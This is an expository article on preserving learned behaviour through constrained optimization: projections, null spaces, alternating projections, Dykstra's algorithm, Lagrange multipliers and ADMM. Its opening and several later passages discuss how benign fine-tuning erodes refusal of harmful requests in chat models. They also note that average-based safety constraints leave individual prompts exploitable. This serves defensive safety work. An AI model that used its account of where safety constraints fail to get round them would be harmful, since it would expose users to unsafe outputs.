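# Projection and Constrained Optimization for Preserving What a Model Has Learned

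## The problem of learning something new without losing something old

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to fit new data, and the ordinary procedure does nothing to preserve what the model learned before. A model that learns a second task therefore often gets worse at the first, which researchers call forgetting. Several fields of machine learning have arrived at much the same remedy, which is to express the old behaviour as a constraint and allow only parameter changes that satisfy it. This is constrained optimization, and one of its main tools is projection, which replaces a forbidden change with the nearest allowed one.

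When a company adapts a chat model to a customer's needs, the old behaviour it risks losing includes what the model learned in safety training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (briefly trained further) OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, an open chat model that had learned to refuse harmful requests, on 1,600 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 1.0% of 288 harmful test requests. Afterwards it complied with between 24% and 36%, depending on the random seed. Seven other models given the same training refused about as often as before. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split with only 100 GSM8K problems. On a five-point harmfulness scale, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while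 LLaMA-3.2-3B stayed at about 1.1 under the same light form of fine-tuning. Developers cannot foresee this erratic damage by reading the training data, which is a fair reason to constrain the training itself.

### The common template

Let θ stand for the full list of parameters. A loss is a number that is high when the model does badly; write L_new(θ) for the loss on the new task and L_old(θ) for the loss on the behaviour to be kept. The problem is then

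minimize L_new(θ), subject to L_old(θ) ≤ τ.

The developer sets the threshold τ in advance as the most deterioration they will accept. In the OLMo case, L_new would measure errors in arithmetic, L_old could be the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer, and τ might be 2%. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes L_new without the constraint on L_old.

Another option is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) notes that rehearsal often gives old and new tasks equal weight, whereas a constrained method prioritizes the old tasks and learns the new one only as far as the constraints allow. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, point out that setting a very small tolerance in the constraints can make the problem infeasible, because no setting of the parameters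 does well enough on every task at once. The smallest feasible tolerance depends on how similar the tasks are, the capacity of the model, and how well the stored examples represent the old data.

### Points, sets and projections

Suppose a model had only two parameters. Each setting of them would be a point on a flat map, and the height of the ground at that point would be the new loss. The gradient is an arrow that points in the steepest uphill direction from the current point, and gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way. The same ideas apply to a 13-billion-parameter model, whose map has 13 billion dimensions.

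Suppose we shade every point on the same map where L_old is at most τ. The shaded region is called the constraint set, or feasible set. A safety-trained model starts inside it. Fine-tuning on arithmetic moves the model toward lower arithmetic loss, and if that takes it outside the region, the old behaviour is no longer good enough. Projection moves a point to the nearest point in a set. If the shaded region were a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin and training had reached (3, 4), which is 5 units from the origin, projection would move the model to (0.6, 0.8), the point on the disc's edge in the same direction.

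Finding the nearest point on a disc takes one line of arithmetic. Nobody has a formula for the edge of the region in which a large network still refuses harmful requests, or for the nearest point on that edge. The only way to tell whether a given point is in the region is to evaluate the model there. Practical methods therefore replace the true region with a simple shape close to the starting point, such as a ball, everything on one side of a flat boundary, or a subspace, and project onto that. With several constraints, one can project onto each in turn, though whether the process converges depends on the shapes of the sets.

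A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space. Projecting the vector (3, 4, 5) onto the floor removes its height and leaves (3, 4, 0). The matrix P that does this is called a projector. Its complement, I − P, keeps only the part that P removes, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) applies such a pair to a language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes while processing a prompt. One projector isolates the component in a few directions tied to refusal, and the other leaves the remaining directions free for the new task.

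The most important subspace here is the null space, which consists of all weight changes that leave the outputs on the protected inputs unchanged. Suppose a layer takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results, and the only protected input is (1, 0). Adding (0, 5) to the weights changes the output on that input by 1·0 + 0·5 = 0, so (0, 5) is in the null space. The same weight change shifts the output on the unprotected input (1, 1) by 1·0 + 1·5 = 5.

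With thousands of protected inputs, the standard way to find the null space is the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values. Suppose the protected inputs are the columns of a matrix, and each is a point in a cloud. Large singular values correspond to directions in which the cloud is long, and tiny ones to directions in which it is thin. A weight change confined to the thin directions hardly affects the protected outputs. If the cloud has no thin directions, the projector removes the whole update.

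### Measuring change in a model's answers

A language model produces probabilities over possible answers, so its developers need a measure of how far those probabilities have moved, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an old distribution p and a new distribution q over answers y, it is the sum over all y of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero only when p and q are the same. If a model used to refuse a certain request with probability 0.99 and now refuses it with probability 0.75, the divergence is about 0.24. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.60. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

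The Fisher matrix F relates this measure to changes in the parameters. It describes how strongly the model's output probabilities change along each direction in parameter space. For a small change Δθ, the KL divergence between the old and new models is roughly ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. Suppose again that there are two parameters, and that F has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along the first parameter gives a divergence of 0.5, while a step of the same length along the second gives 0.00005, ten thousand times less.

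Real models appear to have this lopsided shape. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix block by block, in compressed form, from 100 safe completions. They found that a small number of directions carried most of the sensitivity, and they call the span of those directions the alignment sensitivity subspace. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related matrix and describes the old loss as a valley with steep walls in a few directions and a nearly level floor in the rest. An update along the floor can travel some way without raising the old loss much. However, the quadratic formula is an approximation whose error grows as the cube of the step, so a subspace derived from it describes the loss near the starting point but may not describe it where training ends.

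### Four fields, one problem

Continual learning studies models that learn a sequence of tasks without full access to the earlier data. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces a method that stores a small set of examples from each past task and requires that the loss on each set not rise while the model learns the next task. The loss may fall, so learning a new task can also improve performance on earlier ones.

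In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) maximizes expected reward while keeping expected costs, which are counted separately from the reward, under set limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the same formulation as the foundation of the field. The limits correspond only loosely to "old behaviour", because they are standing requirements that the agent need not have learned earlier. Otherwise the same template applies, with negative reward as the new loss.

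Model editing corrects or adds particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Ikram and colleagues minimize the loss on the edits while keeping the loss on a reference dataset within a tolerance of its original value.

Researchers use several versions of the constraint when fine-tuning safety-trained models. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) caps the success rate of harmful queries. This rate is close to what a developer cares about, but it is computed by counting successes and failures, so it gives gradient descent no usable gradient. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two substitutes that have gradients, the average loss on a set of safety examples and the distance between the new parameters and those of the original safe model.

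| Field | What the model learns | What it must keep | How the constraint reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | The current task | Skill on earlier tasks | Loss on stored examples of each earlier task ≤ its value before the current task began |
| Safe reinforcement learning | A policy with high expected reward | Low cost, such as little damage or few unsafe states | Expected total cost ≤ a fixed limit |
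| Model editing | New or corrected facts | Other knowledge and general ability | Change in loss on a reference dataset ≤ a small tolerance |
| Fine-tuning of safety-trained models | A customer's task | Refusal of harmful requests | Success rate of harmful queries, average loss on safety examples, or distance from the original parameters ≤ a limit |

In three of the rows, the developer can assemble the evidence about the constraint beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so a new policy changes the data on which the cost depends. To check a candidate policy, the developer has to run it or estimate its cost from data gathered under the previous policy, which Achiam and colleagues describe as a known difficulty. They address this partly by keeping each new policy within a small KL divergence of the last, inside what they call a trust region.

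### What it can mean to keep a behaviour

The strictest guarantee is that the outputs on a given list of inputs do not change at all. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It edits one weight matrix W at a time and protects a list of facts, typically 100,000 drawn from Wikipedia, which are encoded as the columns of a matrix K₀. It projects the edit Δ into the null space of K₀, so that ΔK₀ = 0 and therefore (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. The layer's response to every listed fact is then unchanged. In practice, K₀ has some component in every direction, so the method treats a direction as part of the null space if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of K₀. The cut-off allows some leakage, meaning change in the protected outputs that survives the projection, but it also limits the squared changes, summed over all the listed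 facts, to at most 0.01 times the squared size of the edit. This is a strong guarantee, though it covers only the facts on the list.

A weaker and more common guarantee, such as the cost limits in safe reinforcement learning, applies only to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of a process that must not exceed a maximum temperature. It explains that the standard formulation keeps the expected cost below its limit over many episodes, but individual violations remain possible.

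*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves the corresponding point for language models. A constraint might allow the average loss on 1,000 safety prompts to rise by at most 0.1. If the loss rises by 2 on 50 of the prompts and doesn't change on the other 950, the average rise is exactly 0.1 and the constraint holds, even though the safe answer has become more than seven times less likely on those 50 prompts. The paper proposes limiting the fraction of prompts that get worse by more than a set amount, which rules out this example if the permitted fraction is below 5%. This constraint is better, but it still limits a rate over a particular dataset, which is only a sample of the requests that matter.

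Users of these methods usually want the behaviour to hold on inputs that nobody has listed, such as a harmful request in a phrasing no benchmark contains, or a fact that no one thought to include among the 100,000. At best, the methods guarantee exact outputs on a list or an average over a distribution. Extending either guarantee to unlisted inputs requires assuming that they resemble the listed ones. The earlier null-space example showed how this can go wrong, because the weight change was harmless on (1, 0) but had a large effect on (1, 1).

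A refusal rate may also not show what has changed inside the model. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of each original model and applied it, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier still distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. A model whose states no longer separated the two could have had the same refusal rate but would need a different repair.

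Chen and colleagues express the assumption of resemblance mathematically. They consider a developer who lacks the original safety data, as is often the case, and instead adds the loss on a proxy dataset to the training objective with weight λ. Their bound on the resulting decline in safety, measured on the original data, has one term that shrinks as λ grows and others that depend only on the mismatch between proxy and original, so increasing λ cannot remove them. In a test with Llama-2-7B, the original data's answers came from GPT-4. A proxy with GPT-4 answers preserved more of what the model had learned than a proxy with the same questions but answers from an older model. The "safety" data in that test were general instructions, so the experiment supports the claim about mismatch but provides little evidence about refusals.

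The alternative, limiting the distance from the original parameters, needs no safety data. In the experiments, however, it left the model less room to learn the new task, and its bound contains a sensitivity constant that a developer cannot measure directly without the original data. The bound also covers only an average over the original safety data, while someone who wants a harmful answer will search for a particular prompt that works.

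## Alternating projections and when they converge

A developer who wants a model to keep several behaviours at once has several constraint sets and needs a parameter setting in their intersection, the set of points they all share. Projecting onto each set separately may be easy even when nobody knows how to project onto the intersection, and alternating projection needs only the separate projections. It projects the starting point onto the first set, projects the result onto the second, and continues through the list, then repeats from the first set. One pass through the list is called a cycle. Censor and Zaknoon (2018) write in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* that this simplicity lets such methods handle problems too large for more sophisticated ones.

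### From linear equations to convex sets

The Polish mathematician Stefan Kaczmarz published the earliest method of this kind in 1937, for systems of linear equations. Write ⟨a, x⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of a and x, and ‖a‖ for the length of a. The equation ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ = bᵢ then describes a flat set, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and projection onto it has a formula:

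xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + [(bᵢ − ⟨aᵢ, xₖ⟩) / ‖aᵢ‖²] aᵢ.

The difference bᵢ − ⟨aᵢ, xₖ⟩ is the amount by which xₖ misses the equation. For the equation x + y = 2 and the point (3, 1), the difference is 2 − 4 = −2 and the squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so the point moves to (2, 0). Kaczmarz proved that cycling through the equations converges to the solution from any starting point if the system has as many equations as unknowns and exactly one solution. Mathematicians ignored the method for about a decade, as Sznajder (2015) recounts in *Kaczmarz Algorithm Revisited*. In 1970 Gordon, Bender and Herman rediscovered it for reconstructing images in computed tomography, and the first medical scanner used it two years later.

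In lecture notes first distributed in 1933, John von Neumann proved that alternating projections onto two subspaces converge to the point in their intersection nearest the starting point. Netyanun and Solmon (2006), in *Iterated Products of Projections in Hilbert Space*, list three mathematicians who later found the same theorem independently. They credit Israel Halperin with the first proof for any finite number of subspaces, in 1962.

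Brègman (1965), in *Finding the common point of convex sets*, went beyond flat sets to convex ones. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a filled disc is convex but its rim alone is not. Bauschke and Combettes (2001) state Brègman's theorem in *A Weak-to-Strong Convergence Principle for Fejér-Monotone Methods in Hilbert Spaces* for any finite number of convex sets that include their own boundaries. If the sets have a common point, cyclic projection from any starting point converges to a common point.

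### Why the distance never grows

The proof rests on one inequality. Let C be a convex set, x a point outside it, p the projection of x onto C, and z any point of C. Seen from p, the directions towards x and towards z form an angle of at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, a short step from p towards z would stay inside C, because C is convex, and would end closer to x than p is. In symbols, ⟨x − p, z − p⟩ ≤ 0, and therefore

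‖x − z‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − z‖² − 2⟨x − p, z − p⟩ ≥ ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − z‖².

So p is closer to z than x is, and the squared distance to z falls by at least the squared distance from x to p. If z is in the intersection, it belongs to every set, so the inequality applies at every step with the same z.

The rest of the proof of Bregman's theorem is short when there are finitely many parameters. The squared moves add up to no more than the initial squared distance to z, so the moves shrink to zero. The iterates also stay in a bounded region, so a subsequence converges to some point x*. Since the moves shrink to zero and each cycle projects onto every set once, x* must lie in all the sets. We can therefore take z to be x*. The distance from the iterates to x* never increases, and it tends to zero along the subsequence, so the whole sequence converges to x*.

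For subspaces, the argument also gives the limit. Each projection removes a component perpendicular to the subspace, and therefore perpendicular to the intersection inside it. The component of the starting point that lies in the intersection stays the same at every step and the rest shrinks to zero, so the iterates converge to the point in the intersection nearest the start.

### Two lines in the plane

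When two lines cross at an angle θ, projecting a point from one line onto the other multiplies its error, the distance to the crossing, by cos θ. A full cycle projects the point onto the other line and back, so it multiplies the error by cos²θ. At 60°, a point 2 units from the crossing moves to 1 unit and then to half a unit, which leaves a quarter of the error. At 10°, a cycle leaves 97% of it.

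| Angle between the lines | Error left after one cycle | Cycles needed to halve the error | Distance to the other line, for a point 1 unit from the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 25% | 1 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 75% | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 97% | 23 | 0.17 |
| 1° | 99.97% | 2,276 | 0.017 |

The same rate holds for two subspaces of any dimension if the angle between them is defined using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Directions that the subspaces share give angles of zero, which do not slow convergence because the projections leave those directions unchanged. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) derives the factor cos²θ, where θ is the smallest nonzero principal angle, called the Friedrichs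 angle.

After n cycles, the worst-case error is exactly cos²ⁿ⁻¹θ times the initial error, where θ is the Friedrichs angle between the two subspaces. In *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*, Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010) attribute the upper bound to Aronszajn and the equality to Kayalar and Weinert. The exponent is 2n − 1 rather than 2n because the first projection does nothing if the starting point already lies in the first subspace. In infinite-dimensional spaces the Friedrichs angle can be zero, and convergence can then be slower than any rate fixed in advance, as *Characterizing arbitrarily slow convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2007) explains. A network has finitely many parameters, so the angles between subspaces of its parameter space are always positive, but they may be tiny.

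With three or more subspaces, the angles between pairs no longer determine the speed of convergence, so a developer who has checked every pair of constraints still doesn't know how long the whole collection will take. For example, if three planes in ordinary space meet pairwise at 60° and all share a line, each cycle of projections leaves an eighth of the error. If they meet only at a point, each cycle leaves about 35% on average over the long run. Badea and colleagues define a number, computed from all the subspaces jointly, and prove that the error shrinks geometrically exactly when that number is below 1.

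### Close to every set, far from the common point

The last column of the table gives the distance from a point on one line to the other line. This distance is r·sin θ, where r is the error, the point's distance from the crossing. At 1°, a point 1 unit from the crossing violates the other constraint by less than 0.02, but needs more than two thousand cycles to get halfway to the crossing.

This gap matters for anyone who monitors training by checking each constraint separately. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove that for two subspaces the distance to each single set has an upper bound that shrinks with the number of cycles and does not depend on the angle at all. No such bound exists for the distance to the intersection. Suppose the start lies in the first subspace, 1 unit from the nearest common point.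 By their formula, after 100 cycles the iterate is within 0.043 of both sets, whatever the angle. The worst angle is about 4°, and there the iterate can still be 0.61 from the common point. Small angles are harmless for the individual violations because slow progress along a line goes with closeness to the other line. (In continual learning, where each set contains the solutions of one task, the individual violation corresponds to forgetting.)

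Choosing the sets at random leads to a similar result. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove that when Kaczmarz's method chooses equations at random, the expected squared violation after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T, however small the angles. Dereziński and Dong had reached this rate earlier the same year. For random projections onto general convex sets, Schliserman and Koren's bound is the same up to logarithmic factors.

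Small violations may be enough for a developer who has set a tolerance for each constraint, but they are poor evidence that a nearby parameter setting satisfies every constraint exactly.

### Curved sets and Dykstra's correction

Bregman's theorem guarantees convergence for convex sets but doesn't give a rate. *Projection methods in conic optimization* (2011) gives the usual condition for geometric convergence, a "regular" intersection, which excludes sets that merely touch. For example, convergence is slow for a disc of radius 1 resting on a horizontal line. If a point on the line is t units from the point of contact, one cycle of projecting onto the disc and back onto the line reduces that distance to t/√(1 + t²). Starting from t = 1, the error after n cycles is 1/√(n + 1), so reaching 0.1 takes 99 cycles and reaching 0.01 takes 9,999.

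For general convex sets, plain alternation also loses von Neumann's guarantee that it converges to the common point nearest the start. Suppose the first set is all points with y ≤ 0, the second is all points with x + y ≤ 0, and the start is (2, 1). Projecting onto the first set gives (2, 0), and projecting that onto the second gives (1, −1), which lies in both sets, so the method stops. But the nearest common point is (0.5, −0.5), which is about 2.12 from the start, compared with 2.24 for (1, −1). When the start is a trained model's parameters, the nearest common point is the one that meets every constraint with the smallest parameter change.

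Richard Dykstra's algorithm finds that point. For each set it stores a correction vector, initially zero. Before each projection onto a set, it adds that set's stored correction to the current point, and afterwards it stores the difference between the vector it projected and the result. In the example, the first cycle visits the same points as before and stores (0, 1) for the first set and (1, 1) for the second. In the second cycle:

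- The method adds (0, 1) to (1, −1), which gives (1, 0). This point already satisfies y ≤ 0, so the projection leaves it alone and the first set's correction returns to zero.
- It adds (1, 1) to (1, 0), which gives (2, 1), and projects onto the second set. The result is (0.5, −0.5).

The initial downward move onto the first set was unnecessary, and the correction undid it. Dykstra proved convergence in 1983 for closed convex cones in finite dimensions (*On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm*, 2023), and the result has since been extended to closed convex sets in general.

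For subspaces, Dykstra's method and plain alternation give identical iterates. *Subspace correction as a general framework for convex optimization algorithms* (2025) shows that every stored correction is perpendicular to its subspace. Adding a perpendicular vector before a projection does not change the result. The same holds for affine subspaces, which are subspaces shifted away from the origin, such as the solution sets of linear equations. Plain alternation therefore works as well as Dykstra's method when all the constraints are linear equations.

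For other sets, the correction requires storing one extra vector per constraint, each as long as the parameter list. The method can also stall. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) show in *On Dykstra's algorithm* that, for a line and a square, it can stall for an arbitrarily long time before it converges. A program that stops when the iterates stop moving could therefore stop too early.

### Sets that do not meet

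All these results assume that the sets share a common point. They may not share one if the tolerances are too strict for the model, or if a developer has estimated the sets from data. Suppose the two sets are the parallel lines y = 0 and y = 1, and the starting point is (3, 5). The iterates go to (3, 0), then to (3, 1), and alternate between those two points forever.

Cheney and Goldstein described the general case for two convex sets in 1959. Censor and Zaknoon report that if a full cycle of projections returns a point to itself, no point in its set is closer to the other set. In finite dimensions, the iterates converge to a pair of nearest points whenever such a pair exists. If the two sets approach each other forever without meeting, like the region above the curve y = 1/x (for positive x) and the region below the horizontal axis, the iterates diverge to infinity. For more than two sets,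 Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that the iterates converge to a repeating cycle with one point in each set if at least one set is bounded.

With a cycle like this, the developer's answer depends on where the program stops. Shorter steps reduce the problem. If each step covers only a fraction λ of the way to the next line, the iterates in the parallel example alternate between heights (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) and 1/(2 − λ). With λ = 0.1 these are 0.47 and 0.53, and both approach 0.5 as λ shrinks. Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved the general result for linear equations in 1983. As λ shrinks, the cycle approaches a point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the individual solution sets. This compromise treats a violated safety constraint like any other violation. Combettes and Bondon's 1999 formulation divides the constraints into hard ones, which the answer must satisfy, and soft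 ones, whose violation it minimizes.

In practice, sets that do not meet are hard to distinguish from sets that meet at a small angle. Two lines that cross at 1° are one unit apart about 57 units from their crossing. Starting there, each cycle of projections shrinks the gap by only 0.03%, so over a short run it looks much like the constant gap between parallel lines.

### Nonconvex sets

The constraint sets of a neural network are generally not convex. The proof above then fails at its first step, because the segment from p to z may leave the set. A point may also have several nearest points in the set, and a tiny movement of that point can then make its projection jump. For example, all points on a circle are equally close to its centre, so a tiny movement across the centre moves the projection to the opposite side of the circle.

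Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, construct a small case in which alternation fails although the sets meet. Their model has four parameters and computes

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

from an input (x₁, x₂). Each of two tasks has one example, and the output on it must be at least 1. The inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Setting u₁ a little above 3 and the other parameters to zero satisfies both constraints. But alternation that starts at zero never finds this solution. For the first task, the shortest route is to raise u₂ to about 1, since raising u₁ alone would take a move three times as long. The second task needs the opposite sign on x₂, and the nearest way to get it is again to change u₂ and v₂. The projections alternate between these two repairs and leave u₁ at zero. After every step the parameters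 are at least 2 units from any common solution, and the model misclassifies one of the two examples. The failure does not depend on one contrived dataset. It persists when the inputs change slightly, and similar constructions work for other starting points.

What survives is local convergence, meaning convergence from a start that is already close enough to a common point. Lewis and Malick proved it in 2008 for two smooth curved surfaces that cross at an angle and do not merely touch, as *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* notes. Schliserman and colleagues prove a version for a class of deep networks with smooth activation functions. They use two regularity conditions:

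- Near the common point, each set must look almost convex, so that the 90° angle in the proof above may shrink only slightly.
- The distance to the intersection must be at most κ times the largest distance to a single set, for some constant κ. For two lines κ is 1/sin(θ/2), which is 2 at 60° and about 11.5 at 10°.

Under these conditions the error shrinks geometrically, but the guaranteed rate worsens with the square of the number of sets when the method visits them in a fixed order. The rate also tends to worsen with depth. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a large pretrained model is a realistic case, because such a model often starts with a low loss on the new tasks and so may be near a joint solution. This is plausible, but how near it must be for the theorem to apply depends on how sharply the model's output curves as its parameters change. Nobody knows that curvature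 for a large language model, so a developer cannot check whether the starting point is close enough.

### Inexact projections

Even with convex sets, a program that finds projections by gradient descent usually stops before reaching the exact nearest point. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, another property that Bauschke and Combettes list. So if each computed projection misses the true one by at most e, a step can increase the distance to a common point by at most e. These errors can add up over many steps, but the projections do not amplify them.

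How much projection errors accumulate depends on the angle between the sets. In the example of two lines crossing at angle θ, suppose each projection lands on the correct line but up to e away from the correct point. The distance rₖ from the crossing then satisfies rₖ₊₁ ≤ cos θ · rₖ + e. In the worst case it stops shrinking at e/(1 − cos θ), which is 2e at 60°, about 66e at 10° and more than 6,500e at 1°. After that, only more accurate projections can reduce it further. This bound does not carry over to nonconvex sets, because an arbitrarily small error can change which of several nearest points the program finds.

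## Penalties, multipliers and alternating-direction methods

Projection works only when the nearest point in the constraint set can be computed. Penalty and multiplier methods need only the values and gradients of the losses, which can be computed during training for a network of any size.

A small example shows how these methods relate to projection. A model has two parameters, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). The old loss is 2x² with a limit of 0.02, so the constraint set is the strip where x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The new loss is ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]. Without a constraint, training goes to (1, 1), where the old loss is 2, a hundred times the limit. Within the strip, the new loss is lowest at (0.1, 1), where it is 0.405. Only x affects the old loss, so strict null-space projection lets only y change and ends at (0, 1). The new loss there is 0.5, which is higher because the projection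 allows no increase in the old loss, even though the limit permits a small one.

### Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty, training minimizes L_new + c·L_old, where c is constant. In the example, the minimum is at y = 1 and x = 1/(1 + 4c). With c = 1, the old loss is 0.08, four times the limit. With c = 10, it is 0.0012, far lower than the limit requires. Only c = 2.25 gives x = 0.1, where the old loss equals the limit.

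The developer knows the limit but has no direct way to know that the coefficient should be 2.25. The coefficient also depends on the units of the losses: doubling the new loss would raise the required coefficient to 4.5, although the limit would still be 0.02. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a network in which half of the weights had to be zero, and a bisection search for the right coefficient took seven complete training runs. Choosing a high coefficient to be safe can also limit new capability. In the analysis of safety fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues, the upper bound on the loss of new capability rises with the penalty weight.

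For convex losses, the right penalty coefficient usually exists, even if it is hard to find, but for nonconvex losses there may be none. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. With a penalty coefficient c, the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x, which curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at an end. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary.

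Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that the usual statistical guarantees of performance on new data apply to the penalized sum, and don't establish whether the model meets the requirement expressed by the penalty.

### Multipliers

A multiplier λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts. The basic method alternates two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_dual · [L_old(θ) − τ])

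θ ← θ − η · [∇L_new(θ) + λ∇L_old(θ)]

Here ∇ denotes a gradient, and η and η_dual are step sizes. The first line, the dual update, raises λ when the old loss is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below. The second line, the primal update, is an ordinary training step with the current λ as the penalty coefficient. Setting η_dual = 0 keeps the penalty coefficient fixed.

At (0.1, 1), the gradient in the x direction is −0.9 for the new loss and 0.4 for the old. The two cancel when the old loss's gradient is multiplied by λ = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. λ is also the rate at which the new loss falls as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit by 0.001 would lower the new loss by about 0.00225.

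The dual step size affects how quickly training finds the correct multiplier λ. Suppose the program uses dual ascent, which minimizes fully over the parameters before each dual update, and starts with λ = 0. The first minimum is (1, 1), where the violation is 1.98. A dual step of 1 raises λ to 1.98 and brings x to 0.112, but the remaining violation is so small that the next update adds only 0.005 to λ. A dual step of 50 raises λ to 99 and pushes x down to 0.0025. Because the slack can never exceed 0.02, λ then falls by at most 1 per update and needs about a hundred updates to come back down. Both runs eventually reach λ = 2.25, whereas a badly chosen penalty coefficient gives the wrong answer however long training lasts.

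Ramirez and colleagues tested this difference on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes. None of the coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier runs reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the coefficient that came closest to it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient, so the experiment is evidence about how much tuning each method needs. The multiplier added about 5% to the running time.

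The overshoot in the second run is a known weakness of multiplier methods. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain that λ is a running sum of past violations, so a long period of violation leaves it too large even after the model satisfies the constraint. λ then falls too far, and the model can repeatedly leave and re-enter the constraint set. The constraint should therefore hold by the end of training, but it may not hold at every step. A developer who stops training early or deploys an intermediate checkpoint may get a model that violates it.

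### The augmented Lagrangian

The sum L_new + λ(L_old − τ) is the Lagrangian of the problem. Hestenes and Powell proposed a remedy for its instability in the late 1960s, which was to add a quadratic penalty on the violation. For a single limit, the resulting augmented Lagrangian is

L_new(θ) + (1/2ρ) · (max(0, λ + ρ[L_old(θ) − τ])² − λ²),

where ρ is the penalty parameter. After minimizing it over θ, the program sets λ to max(0, λ + ρ[L_old(θ) − τ]). With ρ = 50, the value that caused the large overshoot above, x now goes to 0.154, 0.120, 0.110 and 0.105 in the first four rounds. The quadratic term resists a large violation before λ has had time to grow.

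The multiplier λ is still necessary. A quadratic penalty has zero gradient at the limit, but the new loss pushes the model outwards there, so without λ the model would settle past the limit, at 0.154. Raising ρ reduces this overshoot but makes the loss very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows gradient descent.

Many practitioners keep the ordinary Lagrangian and instead add a term to the dual update, proportional to the change in the violation since the previous step. When the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and slows the growth of λ. Engineers call this proportional–integral (PI) control. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that it is equivalent to gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian if the model takes one gradient step between dual updates. The two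 methods produce the same parameters at every step for equality constraints, and converge to the same set of points for inequality constraints such as L_old ≤ τ.

### ADMM and projection

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) dates from the mid-1970s. It splits a problem into two parts and gives each its own copy of the parameters. To minimize f(θ) + h(z) subject to θ = z, it repeats three updates, here in the form given by Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*:

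1. θ ← the minimizer of f(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖²
2. z ← the minimizer of h(z) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖²
3. u ← u + θ − z

Each of the first two updates handles one part of the problem while pulling its copy towards the other. The vector u adds up the differences between the copies, so the pull grows if a difference persists.

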